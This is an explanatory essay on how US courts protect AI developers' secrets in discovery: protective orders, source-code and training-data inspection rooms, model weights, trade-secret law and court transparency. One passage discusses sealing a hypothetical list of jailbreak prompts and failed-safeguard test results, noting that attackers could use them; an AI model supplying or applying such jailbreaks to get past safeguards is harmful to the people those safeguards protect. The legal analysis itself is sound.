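### Secrets that the case does not need

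A secret is best protected when the judge refuses to order its production, as in the Texas case in which Musk's companies wanted OpenAI's source code. OpenAI offered to keep the code out of evidence and to rule out any argument about technical infeasibility that depended on it. Either agreement would have removed most of the reason for the request, but the plaintiffs accepted neither. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas's *Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Hal Ray wrote that this left OpenAI to either give a rival its most closely guarded material or concede that Apple could have built Grok into the iPhone.

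Normally, the party resisting a request has to show why it is improper. Ray kept that rule, but his condition that the plaintiffs first look for the information elsewhere shifts part of the burden to the requesting side. If other judges adopt the condition, AI companies will have good grounds to resist many requests for code, weights or security plans. But a magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

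In January Ray left open whether OpenAI had to search the files of Jan Leike, as the plaintiffs wanted. Leike had led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) before leaving for Anthropic in 2024. In February Ray refused this request too. He thought Leike's documents would be relevant "only minimally, if they are relevant at all", because Leike had no part in the Apple project and had left too early, according to 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI*. This was probably the closest the case came to safety research, since the head of alignment would presumably have written a lot about what was wrong with OpenAI's models.

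Ray took the same approach to Apple in May, in another order from the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas. The plaintiffs wanted Apple to search the files of its chief executive, Tim Cook, and its software chief, Craig Federighi. Ray required them to show that each man probably had "unique relevant evidence not already produced". They did so for Federighi, who was probably a key decision maker on the ChatGPT deal, but not for Cook. Apple also had to hand over its policies on how employees may use AI, but not every document about them. The same test can also lead to disclosure, as when OpenAI won a search of Musk's email accounts at Tesla and SpaceX.

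A judge can also read a document privately before deciding whether the other side may see it. Musk's companies and Apple settled their dispute in September 2026, while the claims against OpenAI continued (Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). OpenAI asked to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine those claims. The judge ordered the parties to show it to him alone, as Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms* reports. He then ruled that it was irrelevant and denied OpenAI access (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). The same procedure would suit a list of weapons prompts, because a judge can easily tell whether the plaintiffs need the prompts or only the failure rate.

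All of this depends on relevance, so it does not help when the lawsuit is about the secret itself. Debevoise notes that in *The New York Times*' case against OpenAI, the court allowed discovery into ChatGPT's source code, but only in a secure room with no internet connection.

### One order, clause by clause

The rules for such a room are long and specific. The *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) is a good example. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang signed it on March 19, 2025, for three suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by authors including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin. It creates three labels.

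| Label | What a company may mark | Who may see it on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Anything that qualifies for protection under Rule 26(c) | Outside lawyers, experts, and staff who need it for the case |
| Highly confidential, attorneys' eyes only | Extremely sensitive material whose disclosure would create a substantial risk of serious harm that no milder measure could avoid | Outside lawyers, experts and designated in-house lawyers |
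| Highly confidential, source code | Material that meets the same test of harm and consists of code, formulas, specifications or schematics that describe software or hardware in detail | Outside lawyers and up to three outside experts |

The court's staff, court reporters and some witnesses may also see the material. A company may mark only the parts of a document that need protection, and it must supply a copy with those parts blacked out for later public use. The other side can challenge these markings at any time.

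Source code stays on a computer with no network connection, at the owner's office, its lawyers' office or another agreed place. People who come to inspect it give five business days' notice and name everyone who will attend. They leave phones, laptops, cameras and flash drives outside. The owner may watch them only from outside the room, and only to check that nobody is copying or recording anything.

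The visitors can take notes on a separate offline computer. They may write down the names of functions and variables but may not copy any lines of code. At the end of the day they take the notes away on a storage device while the owner supervises. The owner must install any licensed analysis software the visitors reasonably ask for, if they supply it seven days ahead.

If the lawyers need code for a brief or an expert report, they put the files in a folder on the computer and ask for printouts. They may request a reasonable number of pages, with no more than 50 consecutive. The owner has five business days to object or provide three numbered paper copies. The lawyers log every file they print and every person who has inspected any of the code. They store the paper in a locked area and move it by hand or by courier, never over a network. When they show it to a witness at a deposition, the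 court reporter does not get a copy.

Recipients may use material under any of the three labels only for this litigation, not for business. Anyone who discloses it by mistake must tell the owner immediately and try to get it back. If a lawyer in another case subpoenas it, the recipient must notify the owner, who can then object. Within 60 days after the case and any appeals end, each recipient must return or destroy the material and certify this in writing. Lawyers may keep archived briefs, transcripts and expert reports, which remain subject to the order.

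A case can last years before the sixty days begin. The *Bartz* plaintiffs sued in 2024, and the court gave final approval to their settlement on July 20, 2026, according to the National Law Review. A lawyer or expert who receives AI secrets early in a suit like that will probably hold them for at least a year.

The source-code rules are strict, but most documents fall under the other two labels, which have much looser rules. In *Bartz* alone, Anthropic produced more than 80,000 documents, according to the *Bartz v Anthropic Case Management Statement* (2026). The New York order requires everyone who holds protected material to take "all due precautions", but outside the source-code tier it does not require encryption, an offline computer or any other specific measure.

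The twelve-page report on weapons advice from the imaginary lawsuit contains no code, so it would probably end up on a law firm's ordinary document system. Under the New York terms, a company would probably mark it attorneys' eyes only and send a copy. Even that label fits slightly awkwardly, because it applies when the law restricts a document or when disclosure would harm the company or someone to whom it owes confidentiality, and harm to strangers is not one of the grounds.

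People who think ordinary orders are enough can reasonably reply that the parties could add a fourth confidentiality label for dangerous material and keep that material in the same review room as the source code. Rule 26(c) lets a judge order this, and the added provision would be about a paragraph long. Lawyers have already made a similar change for training data. But someone has to think of it before the first documents are produced, and plaintiffs' lawyers have little reason to suggest it because they want easy access.

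### People who cannot forget

Some secrets are short enough to remember. An expert who reads that a certain training technique halves costs can remember it without copying any files, and notes that contain no copied code may still describe it. For this kind of information, the choice of who may read it matters more than the security of the room where they read it.

In software and patent cases, courts worked out the main principle that a lawyer's access to a competitor's trade secrets depends on whether the lawyer takes part in competitive decisions. Judges look at the lawyer's actual work, not the job title. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992), Brown Bag accused its competitor Symantec of copying a program. The judge let an independent consultant see Symantec's trade secrets but kept them from Brown Bag's in-house lawyer, and the Ninth Circuit upheld this restriction. The lawyer advised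 Brown Bag on matters such as contracts and marketing, and even an honest person in that position would have trouble ignoring what Symantec was planning.

Outside lawyers can raise the same problem. A lawyer who sees a competitor's secret designs in a patent suit and later writes patent applications for the client might word them to cover those designs, perhaps without meaning to. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, explained in *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010) when a judge may temporarily bar such a lawyer from patent work. The party asking for the bar has to show that its scope and length reasonably match the risk, and the judge should look at each lawyer's role separately. A similar rule could keep lawyers who have read an AI developer's training methods from advising a competing developer.

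The order in the New York authors' case similarly restricts experts. Before showing an expert anything in the top two tiers, the lawyers must investigate whether that person works for, consults for or has worked for a direct competitor of the company whose secrets are at stake. An expert with any of these ties does not qualify, nor does a former employee of the company or anyone who expects to join a competitor. The order defines a direct competitor as any company that develops AI models, tools or services to sell or offer to the public.

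That covers a large share of the people who know how modern AI works. If the lawyers' preferred expert fails the test, they can still try to use that expert by giving the company the person's name and an explanation. The company then has 10 days to ask the judge to stop them. If the expert passes, the lawyers do not have to disclose the name unless the expert comes to inspect source code. The test also looks only at what the expert expects when the lawyers hire them, so it doesn't stop an expert from joining an AI company two years later, although the duty to keep the secrets would continue.

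Distrust of the recipients alone will probably not persuade a court to limit disclosure. A lower court ordered Micron, the American memory-chip maker, to produce source code to lawyers for Yangtze Memory Technologies, a state-owned Chinese competitor. Micron feared that the code would end up in the wrong hands. Royka and Zuziak (2025), in *Managing source code discovery in patent and high tech intellectual property litigation*, report that the Federal Circuit refused to reverse the order because Micron had only a "suspicion". Supporters of ordinary orders would say that the court was right, because any company can suspect its opponent, and secrecy would defeat discovery if suspicion were enough. But an AI developer that fears a foreign intelligence service would struggle to meet this standard, because it will seldom have evidence in advance about a particular lawyer or expert.

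The main deterrent against deliberate leaks is punishment. Anyone who willfully violates the New York order risks contempt of court, which can mean fines or even jail. A lawyer also risks professional discipline and losing the trust of judges in later cases. That trust probably matters a lot, because a few firms bring many of the AI lawsuits. Rohit Nath of the firm Susman Godfrey, for example, signed for the authors both in New York and in the suit against Anthropic. Such firms have a strong reason to protect one company's files if they hope to see another's in a later case.

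Repeat business also has a drawback, because the same people can learn the secrets of several competing developers. The clause limiting the use of material to a single case is meant to address this, but the parties do not always agree on what it means. In the music publishers' suit against Anthropic, the company asked the court to clarify how the protective order applied to material from *Bartz*, and the dispute lasted for weeks, according to the law firm McKool Smith.

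Penalties for violating a protective order don't stop a hacker from breaking into a law firm, and they can't make a leaked secret confidential again. Such violations do happen, as a later section describes.

### Training data does not fit in the room

When authors sued AI companies, their lawyers needed to search the training data for copies of the authors' books. OpenAI and the authors in *Tremblay* agreed on rules for this search in 2024, and a magistrate judge adopted them (Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024)). The authors' lawyers could see the data in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet connection. They could take notes but not copies. According to Futurism, this was the first time OpenAI had let an outside party look at its training data. The patent law firm Sterne Kessler describes the rules as one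 of the first standalone protocols of this kind and says that parties to other cases have borrowed from them.

Anthropic's version is the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025), from *Bartz*. Visitors had to show a government photo ID and sign a log every day. The inspection computer came with the programming language Python and four common packages for analyzing data and text, and Anthropic agreed to install other tools on reasonable request. Visitors who wanted to take anything away copied it into a folder named "Print Request", recorded the file and line numbers it came from, and waited up to five business days for Anthropic to release it or object.

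These protocols copy the source-code rules almost step for step, which causes trouble because training data is so much larger than source code. Sterne Kessler compares the roughly 100 million lines of code in Meta's Facebook app with the 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) on which Meta trained its Llama 3 model. Nobody can sit in a room and read that much data the way a person can read code. The *Tremblay* plaintiffs had to cancel a search for one of their works in one dataset because it was going to take more than six hours.

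Soon afterwards, the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the complete GPT-4 dataset. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which tracks AI copyright cases, reported that the dataset had apparently been difficult to navigate under the inspection rules. The data stayed in the secure room only until those rules made the plaintiffs' work impractical. Probably the most serious objection to relying on ordinary protective orders is that a judge has to let each side prove its case, so security measures that prevent it from doing so may not last.

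Lawyers have since found several ways to answer the question without moving the data:

- A developer can list the works in a dataset, or compute a short digital fingerprint (a hash) of each one, and let authors compare their own books with the list. This shows whether a file is there without exposing the rest, although a hash only catches exact copies.
- It can supply search tools suited to the material. In the record labels' suit against the AI music service Udio, the plaintiffs could use Audible Magic, a program that recognizes recordings, to analyze the audio in the training data.
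- A judge can exclude data that the developer collected but did not use. In *Kadrey v. Meta* the court limited production to the processed datasets because the raw data was "massive compared to the datasets actually used".

Sampling helps protect user conversations. The protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* uses two anonymized samples of five million rows each, with a formula from the music publishers' case against Anthropic. Judge Stein approved a much larger sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, partly because the existing protective order covers it, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). While OpenAI was publicly fighting that demand, it said it would push for the newspaper's lawyers to view the conversations only in a secured environment. Seeking a stricter version of the usual rules suggests that OpenAI's lawyers thought such rules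 could work.

All of these methods take time to negotiate. In a copyright case against Google, the parties told the judge in October 2025 that they were still at an impasse over producing certain datasets and confirming which ones Google had used (*In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2025)). They had 133 days left to finish gathering evidence.

### Model weights

Nobody has yet had to work out, at least in public, a protocol for inspecting a leading company's model weights. The New York order does not mention weights, and they are not quite "computer code" or "formulas", though a judge would probably stretch the definition to cover them. The order's limit of 50 printed pages is no use for a file of billions of numbers.

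Weights are arguably easier to protect than code, though they are harder to inspect. An expert can test whether a model repeats a novel or gives advice on explosives by typing questions into it on the developer's computers. A few experts might need to see the model's internal workings, for example to show that a company built in a certain refusal. They could send their programs to the developer and get back only the results. Neither method requires a copy of the weights to leave the developer, whereas the *Tremblay* dataset had to be moved because searching it on site was too slow.

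A developer's opponents may not trust it to run the tests, however. In *The New York Times*' case, OpenAI gave the newspapers two virtual machines on which to search its training data, and its engineers accidentally erased the search data on one of them. *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024) describes how the plaintiffs had to redo weeks of work at considerable cost. After such an incident, a judge may decide that the plaintiffs need their own copy. That might be an acceptable risk for training data, but it would be a very bad idea for the weights of a model that can help plan a cyberattack. It would be safer for the court to appoint an independent technical expert to run the tests.

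### Experts who cannot do the work

Some of the strongest complaints about protective orders come from experts who work under them and think the rules are already too strict. Andrew Schulman, who examines source code for lawsuits, writes in *Source Code Protective Orders, from the perspective of a source-code examiner* (2019) that attorneys often agree to access restrictions without thinking about how their own experts will do the work. The expert then finds that the tools are missing, or that the printing limit is too low to show how a program fits together.

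In *Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis* (2026), Bob Zeidman, an expert witness in software cases, says that parties with poor arguments have been using outdated orders to gain an unfair advantage. One problem is that an expert working in a sealed room cannot use any tool that runs on a remote server, and many of the best tools now do. Zeidman has an interest in easier access, but so does anyone who needs to prove a case against a company that holds all the evidence.

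If the rules really do prevent experts from finding things, they are probably also good at preventing the theft of AI secrets. But a plaintiff whose expert can't make progress will go back to the judge, and judges do relax the rules. In a 2019 New York case, one side refused to print part of its source code and the court ordered it to produce the code, according to K&L Gates' *Opternative, Inc. v. Jand, Inc*. A developer that wants its secrets to stay in the review room therefore has a practical reason to provide fast computers, good search tools and somebody on hand to fix problems.

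## The view that some AI secrets need stronger protection

Ordinary protective orders suit secrets that are kept in files and mainly interest the owner's competitors. Some of what an AI company knows is harder to contain. Someone who reads about its best techniques can remember them, foreign governments want them, and a few of its test results could help someone hurt people. A company chooses its own employees and suppliers, but in a lawsuit the judge and the opposing lawyers decide who else reads its files. People who see discovery as a security risk want special rules for this material, even if that makes some claims harder to prove.

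### Know-how that fits in a conversation

The most detailed public study of how AI know-how leaks is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from RAND, an American research organization that does a lot of work on national security. It draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts in AI and security. According to the study, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike stolen weights, which let a thief run one model, a stolen training method can be used on every later model too, and that could help a country with fewer chips catch up.

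Companies struggle to guard algorithmic insights because their staff have to discuss them. These insights appear in code, design documents, slides, chat messages and people's memories. Workshop participants thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, used in nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. They mainly advise compartmentalizing, so that fewer people know a whole method and fewer devices store it.

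When opposing lawyers request all documents and communications about a training run, the company has to gather the scattered pieces into one collection. A spy inside its network would have to do that work alone. The collection is also protected unevenly. Under the New York authors' order, for instance, the strict rules for source code probably wouldn't cover a chat message explaining a technique.

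Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 "attack vectors", or ways for an adversary to get at a secret, ranging from phishing to a military takeover of the building. None of them is a court order, partly because the list covers only people who obtain an insight without authorization, and a lawyer who receives a file under a judge's order has authorization. They also warn that the list is not exhaustive, so the omission of discovery is not evidence that discovery is safe. They don't call for courts to change anything or say which insights deserve protection. But three of their entries come close to describing what happens in a lawsuit.

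One entry is the extra, less secure copy. Backups and local copies often get less attention than the original, and they contributed to breaches at Uber, Heathrow Airport and the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Documents held by the other side's law firm are copies of this kind, stored on computers the company can't inspect. Another entry is vendors with access to information, which in a lawsuit would include the firms that host documents, the court reporters and the consultants. The third is "organizational leverage", in which an adversary builds up financial or legal power over an organization and uses it to force access. The researchers are thinking of investments and grants, and cite the Justice Department's accusation that the Chinese company Huawei used ordinary business relationships to steal trade secrets, but a lawsuit is a more direct kind of legal leverage.

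The study also defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. The second should stop a professional hacker who spends several weeks and up to $10,000. The third should stop a disgruntled insider, or ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. It requires formal classification of data, a program to detect insider threats and divided networks. The fourth should stop the standard operations of leading state hackers, and can involve isolated facilities and government-style vetting of staff.

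If a developer at the third level sends its documents to a firm at the first, hackers will target the firm. A judge could therefore require the recipient to match the sender's level, which would be much more precise than the New York order's "all due precautions". But a small firm representing injured people could hardly afford a third-level system, so this rule could decide the case by making it too expensive for the plaintiffs to pursue. It would be fairer to make the developer pay, perhaps by hosting the documents itself in a system that the plaintiffs' lawyers can search without the developer watching them.

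How much a leaked insight would matter depends on its age and on who gets it. If methods keep improving at the historical rate and a technique reaches opposing lawyers two years after its invention, the field will have become about eight times as efficient in the meantime. A thief also needs chips, data and good engineers to use the technique. But some insights stay useful. The researchers' example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Stealing that technique early would have helped the thief with every model they built afterwards.

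The experts at the workshop worried most about people, such as employees who say too much at conferences or take their knowledge to a new job. AI companies often hire each other's researchers, so a few lawyers who risk contempt of court if they leak probably add little to what already gets out. For ordinary know-how, this seems a good reason not to be alarmed about discovery. It is a weaker reason for model weights, which nobody can memorize, and for a method of making a weapon, which will be just as dangerous in two years.

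### What counts as a trade secret

The main legal category for valuable private information is the trade secret. The federal definition, in section 1839(3) of Title 18 of the US Code, covers almost any business, scientific, technical or engineering information, whether or not anyone has written it down. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Proper means include reverse engineering and independent discovery. California's definition is similar.

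AI companies can usually meet the first condition. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), for example, xAI told a court that its staff sign confidentiality terms, can open only the datasets they need, and lose access when a project ends. Handing over a document under a protective order normally doesn't destroy its secrecy, because the recipients have a duty to keep it confidential.

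The second condition is harder. Companies can more easily claim specific "nuts and bolts" information, such as a recipe, than general descriptions, because a competitor can copy a recipe directly (Hattingh 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI). Legal scholars have noticed that AI companies tend to claim too much. The owner also has to prove its claim. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies because the jury had been told that Comet's competitor, XP Power, had to prove that the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered (Law360, *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*).

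### Why a judge can still order production

A company cannot withhold a document just by proving that it contains a trade secret. The Supreme Court observed in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that the law gives trade secrets no absolute privilege. Section 1060 of California's Evidence Code does create a trade-secret privilege, but it does not apply when it would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice. An absolute privilege would be unworkable because a manufacturer could use it to hide a poisonous ingredient in a secret formula, and nobody could sue for trade-secret theft if both sides could withhold the evidence.

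The Tenth Circuit's decision in *Centurion Industries v. Warren Steurer* (1981) sets out the usual steps for deciding whether a party must produce a trade secret in discovery. The party resisting discovery has to show that the information is a trade secret and that disclosing it might be harmful. The other side then has to show that the information is relevant and necessary to the case. If both succeed, the judge weighs the need against the likely harm and can order full production, production on conditions, or none.

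In the imaginary suit over the chatbot's weapons advice, the company could easily show that the training change described in its test report is a trade secret, because a competitor would want to know how to cut the same failure rate. The victims would answer that they need the details to prove how cheaply the company could have fixed the problem before launch. The judge would probably order the company to hand them over, but only to outside lawyers and experts.

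That compromise seems reasonable, but it changes what the judge weighs. Under a protective order, the injury is whatever follows from showing the document to a few people who have promised to keep it secret. If the judge assumes they will, the injury seems close to zero and almost any real need outweighs it. People who want stronger protection can fairly object that the judge should multiply the chance of a leak by the damage it would do. The result is small for a battery design, but even a small chance of a leak might be too much if the secret is the weights of a model that can plan cyberattacks. Judges have no standard way to estimate that chance, though.

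Congress added a further protection for owners in 2016. Under section 1835(b) of Title 18, a court may not order the disclosure of information that its owner claims as a trade secret until the owner has had a chance to explain, in a sealed filing, why it should stay confidential. This also protects owners who are not parties to the case. The judge can still order disclosure after reading the filing. The section belongs to the chapter on trade-secret theft, so it probably doesn't apply to a negligence or copyright suit, in which an AI company would have to rely on Rule 26(c). It also does not require the judge to consider danger to anyone other than the owner.

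### Dangerous information with no price

A safety-relevant secret is information whose release could help someone cause serious harm, steal a model or defeat its safeguards, whatever its commercial value. Trade-secret law has no such category, so it protects a dangerous document only if the document is also worth money to a competitor.

Suppose a newspaper asks the court to unseal the test report's list of prompts. Most are jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The company could argue that the list is a trade secret because its staff worked hard to compile it, a competitor could use it to test its own chatbot, and developers pay outsiders who report jailbreaks. The newspaper would reply that any user might find the same prompts by accident, and that the company has since fixed the weakness, so the list is no longer worth anything to a competitor. A judge could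 reasonably agree with the newspaper. But jailbreaks sometimes work on other developers' models too, and those developers would not be in court to tell the judge.

The results of a failed safeguard test are even harder to defend as a trade secret. If they were released, the company would mainly lose customers and goodwill, and courts expect companies to put up with that kind of embarrassment. But an attacker could also use them to choose which safeguard to try first.

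Existing law already covers part of this gap. Rule 26(c) protects more than trade secrets, and a judge can find that the danger a document poses is good cause to restrict it. Judge Corley did much the same in the Tumbler Ridge case when she excluded the weapons advice from the logs she ordered released, although the shooter's conversations were clearly not OpenAI's trade secret.

But somebody has to raise the point, and the labels in orders like the New York one do not include danger to the public as a ground. Adding it as a ground for the strictest label would hardly hurt the plaintiffs, because their lawyers could still read everything. This is probably the most convincing and least burdensome part of the case for stronger protection.

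Keeping dangerous material from the plaintiffs altogether would be a much bigger step. Victims who can't see the prompts may not be able to show that the company tested the very thing that later happened. A judge could read the list privately and let the plaintiffs have a summary, but then they have to trust a summary that their opponent probably wrote. (Courts have long experience of this problem with classified evidence, where they sometimes rely on lawyers with security clearances.)

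### Proving that a model used a stolen secret

So far, no plaintiff is publicly known to have had a strong reason to demand a leading developer's weights. A trade-secret suit between two developers could create such a reason, and one suit of this kind came fairly close to doing so.

xAI said eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. It alleged that one engineer had uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account and that another had copied code and internal papers to a personal device. In September xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of being behind the alleged thefts.

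Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the first version of xAI's complaint in February 2026. Some American courts assume that a person who moves to a similar job at a competitor will inevitably use the old employer's secrets, but California law rejects this. xAI therefore had to allege facts suggesting that OpenAI itself had acquired, disclosed or used the secrets, and it had mostly described what the engineers did before they were due to join. One engineer never joined, because OpenAI withdrew its job offer after xAI won a temporary order keeping the engineer out. The order protected xAI's code but left xAI unable to argue that OpenAI had used anything that engineer took. The other engineer did start work, but xAI did not allege any use of its secrets in the new job, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes.

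xAI tried again and lost again in June. Judge Lin held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). She called it "futile" to continue and dismissed the case for good, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The case therefore ended before anyone had to work out how xAI could prove that its code had shaped one of OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, published by a law firm in Boston after the first dismissal, explains the difficulty. In most trade-secret cases the proof is visible from outside. The software company Autodesk could point to a competitor's program that had the same odd bugs as its own. In a 2019 case the self-driving car company WeRide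 showed that a new competitor had demonstrated advanced driving skills only ten weeks after one of WeRide's executives left. An expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and the judge found this enough for a preliminary injunction.

Outside evidence of theft is much weaker in AI, because developers constantly release models with new abilities and even they can't trace an ability to a particular piece of code or data. Beck Reed Riden concludes that a plaintiff may never find out whether stolen code shaped a model unless it can examine the defendant's weights, training data, internal systems and records of how it built the model. That plaintiff would be a direct competitor. It would also need experts who understand frontier models, and the best of them tend to work for developers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the weights could reveal some of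 the methods used to make them.

A judge would not need to grant all of such a request. Weights are poor evidence of copied source code. The defendant's code archive, which records who added what and when, would be much more direct evidence, as would engineers' messages and the logs of training runs. Weights would matter more if the plaintiff accused the defendant of stealing its weights or training a model on its chatbot's answers. Even then, experts could compare the two models on the defendant's computers. So in this kind of case, too, know-how is the evidence that most needs protecting, because archives and messages are full of it.

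Judge Lin's rulings also protected OpenAI's secrets more thoroughly than any protective order could have. A plaintiff has to describe wrongdoing by the defendant in some detail before it can examine the defendant's models for traces of theft. Some real thefts will therefore go unpunished, because the defendant holds the evidence the plaintiff needs for its complaint.

### Hostile litigants and foreign money

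A competitor might sue mainly to see what the other side has. OpenAI accused Musk of this, and Micron feared something similar when lawyers for a state-owned Chinese chipmaker asked for its source code. Another worry is litigation funding, in which an investor pays for someone else's lawsuit in return for a share of the winnings. No general federal rule requires plaintiffs to reveal who is paying, though some judges and states require it. A hostile government could in theory fund a suit against an AI company through a chain of investment firms, influence the choice of lawyers and experts, and obtain the documents the company hands over.

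The worry that foreign funders could use discovery to spy has some basis. Foreign money does reach American lawsuits, and Purplevine IP, a company based in Shenzhen, has financed patent suits against Samsung. But the hope of profit is enough to explain such an investment. Few, if any, cases of a foreign funder using discovery to spy have been documented, and there is no public example involving AI. Funders do not always have to be named, however, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence against the worry than it would otherwise be.

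The procedural obstacles matter more. A funder is not a party to the case, and the New York order does not list funders among the people who may see protected documents. To learn what those documents contain, a funder would have to get a lawyer or expert to break the order. The suit would also be slow and public, it would have to survive a motion to dismiss, and discovery would cover only documents relevant to its claims. The plaintiff would have to open its own files too, as Musk's companies found when OpenAI won a search of his email accounts.

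Foreign intelligence services have easier methods than suing. The RAND study estimates that a leading state's standard operation could use 100 experienced people for a year and up to $10 million. That would pay for a lawsuit, but also for a great deal of phishing, bribery and hacking. A government can even benefit from someone else's lawsuit by waiting for an honest plaintiff to obtain the documents and then breaking into the plaintiff's law firm.

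Requiring plaintiffs to name their funders to the judge would be a sensible precaution and would place little burden on honest plaintiffs. It would not make law firms' computers more secure, and those are the bigger risk.

### The same argument against a public summary

AI companies also invoke trade secrets outside discovery, sometimes for information that seems harmless. California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources, the number of data points, how the developer cleaned them and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. The law has no exception for trade secrets.

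xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect, and the next day published a limited summary that it said gave nothing away. It relied partly on the Fifth Amendment, under which the government must pay for private property that it takes. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property of this kind. In its motion xAI argued that if competitors learned where its data came from, they would immediately go and get whatever they were missing.

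It also cited the secure-room order in *Tremblay*, the authors' suit against OpenAI, as a sign that courts recognize information about training data as a trade secret. This proves very little, because OpenAI and the authors had agreed on those rules, and a judge who adopts an agreed order does not decide whether each thing it covers is a trade secret. If agreed orders settled that question, companies could create trade secrets by agreeing to them.

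Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). But xAI had admitted that many AI companies use overlapping data, and had never alleged that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bernal criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

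A judge could ask the same of a company that wants special treatment for its documents in discovery, requiring it to identify the sensitive pages, say what a reader could do with them and explain why the usual protective order is not enough. The company can do this in a sealed filing, so the explanation need not leak the secret. Without this condition, companies would probably claim stronger protection for nearly everything, much as Meta tried to seal large parts of the *Kadrey* papers.

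xAI's weakness was that the law asks for so little. Hattingh suggests that a developer with a clever new way of filtering data could say that it filters its data without revealing how. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summary to an ingredient label and notes that the law does not ask for datasets, algorithms or source code. Some of the information would also help with security. Outsiders who know where the data came from can better judge the risk that somebody planted harmful material in it.

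The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, which heard argument on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The free-speech claim could matter most. xAI argues that the law unconstitutionally compels it to speak, and Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would eventually win on that claim. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten the safety disclosures required by California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

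SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to describe how they plan to prevent catastrophes, already exempt trade secrets. The exemption makes the laws easier to defend in court, but Hattingh thinks it also creates problems. One foreseeable problem is that a developer can leave a safeguard out of its public plan because a competitor might copy it. Outsiders who want to know whether the safeguard works may then have to sue to find out.

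## The view that secrecy in court is the greater danger

Outsiders learn from a lawsuit only if some of the evidence becomes public, and in American product cases much of it never does. Reporters, plaintiffs' lawyers and campaigners for open courts think this does more harm than leaks do. They accept that companies have genuine secrets, but say that companies mark far too much material confidential, judges rarely check, and people go on buying products whose makers already know the danger. *Court Secrecy in Drug Product Liability Cases* (Hong, 2019) cited two drug lawsuits then under way as examples of courts keeping public health information from the public.

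Most of the evidence for this view comes from decades of lawsuits against drug makers. There is strong evidence of how often courts keep hazards secret, but much weaker evidence of how many people were hurt as a result.

### Who may look at a court file

The public's right to read court records comes from the common law, and the Supreme Court recognized it in *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978). A reader doesn't have to be involved in the case or give a reason. The right has limits, and in *Nixon* the Court refused to give broadcasters copies of the White House tapes that jurors had heard at a Watergate trial.

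*Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984) set another limit on openness. Keith Rhinehart, who led a small religious group in Washington State, sued the newspaper for defamation, and its lawyers used discovery to ask who the group's members and donors were. The trial judge made the group answer but barred the newspaper from publishing what it learned that way. The Supreme Court upheld the ban because the newspaper had the names only through a court order and could still print anything it found out by other means. The rule protects people who never chose to be in a lawsuit. They now include ChatGPT users, since the publishers' lawyers in New York have 20 million of their conversations.

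Documents filed with the court are treated differently, and *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006) shows how strict appeals judges can be about sealing them. A police detective had sued the city, which argued, among other things, that releasing police papers would endanger informants' lives. The Ninth Circuit found this argument too general because the city had not explained how any particular document would endanger them. An AI company that tells a court only that its test results are "dangerous" should expect the same answer.

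So the law on filed documents already favors the public. The open-court side's main complaint is that judges don't apply it.

### What Reuters counted

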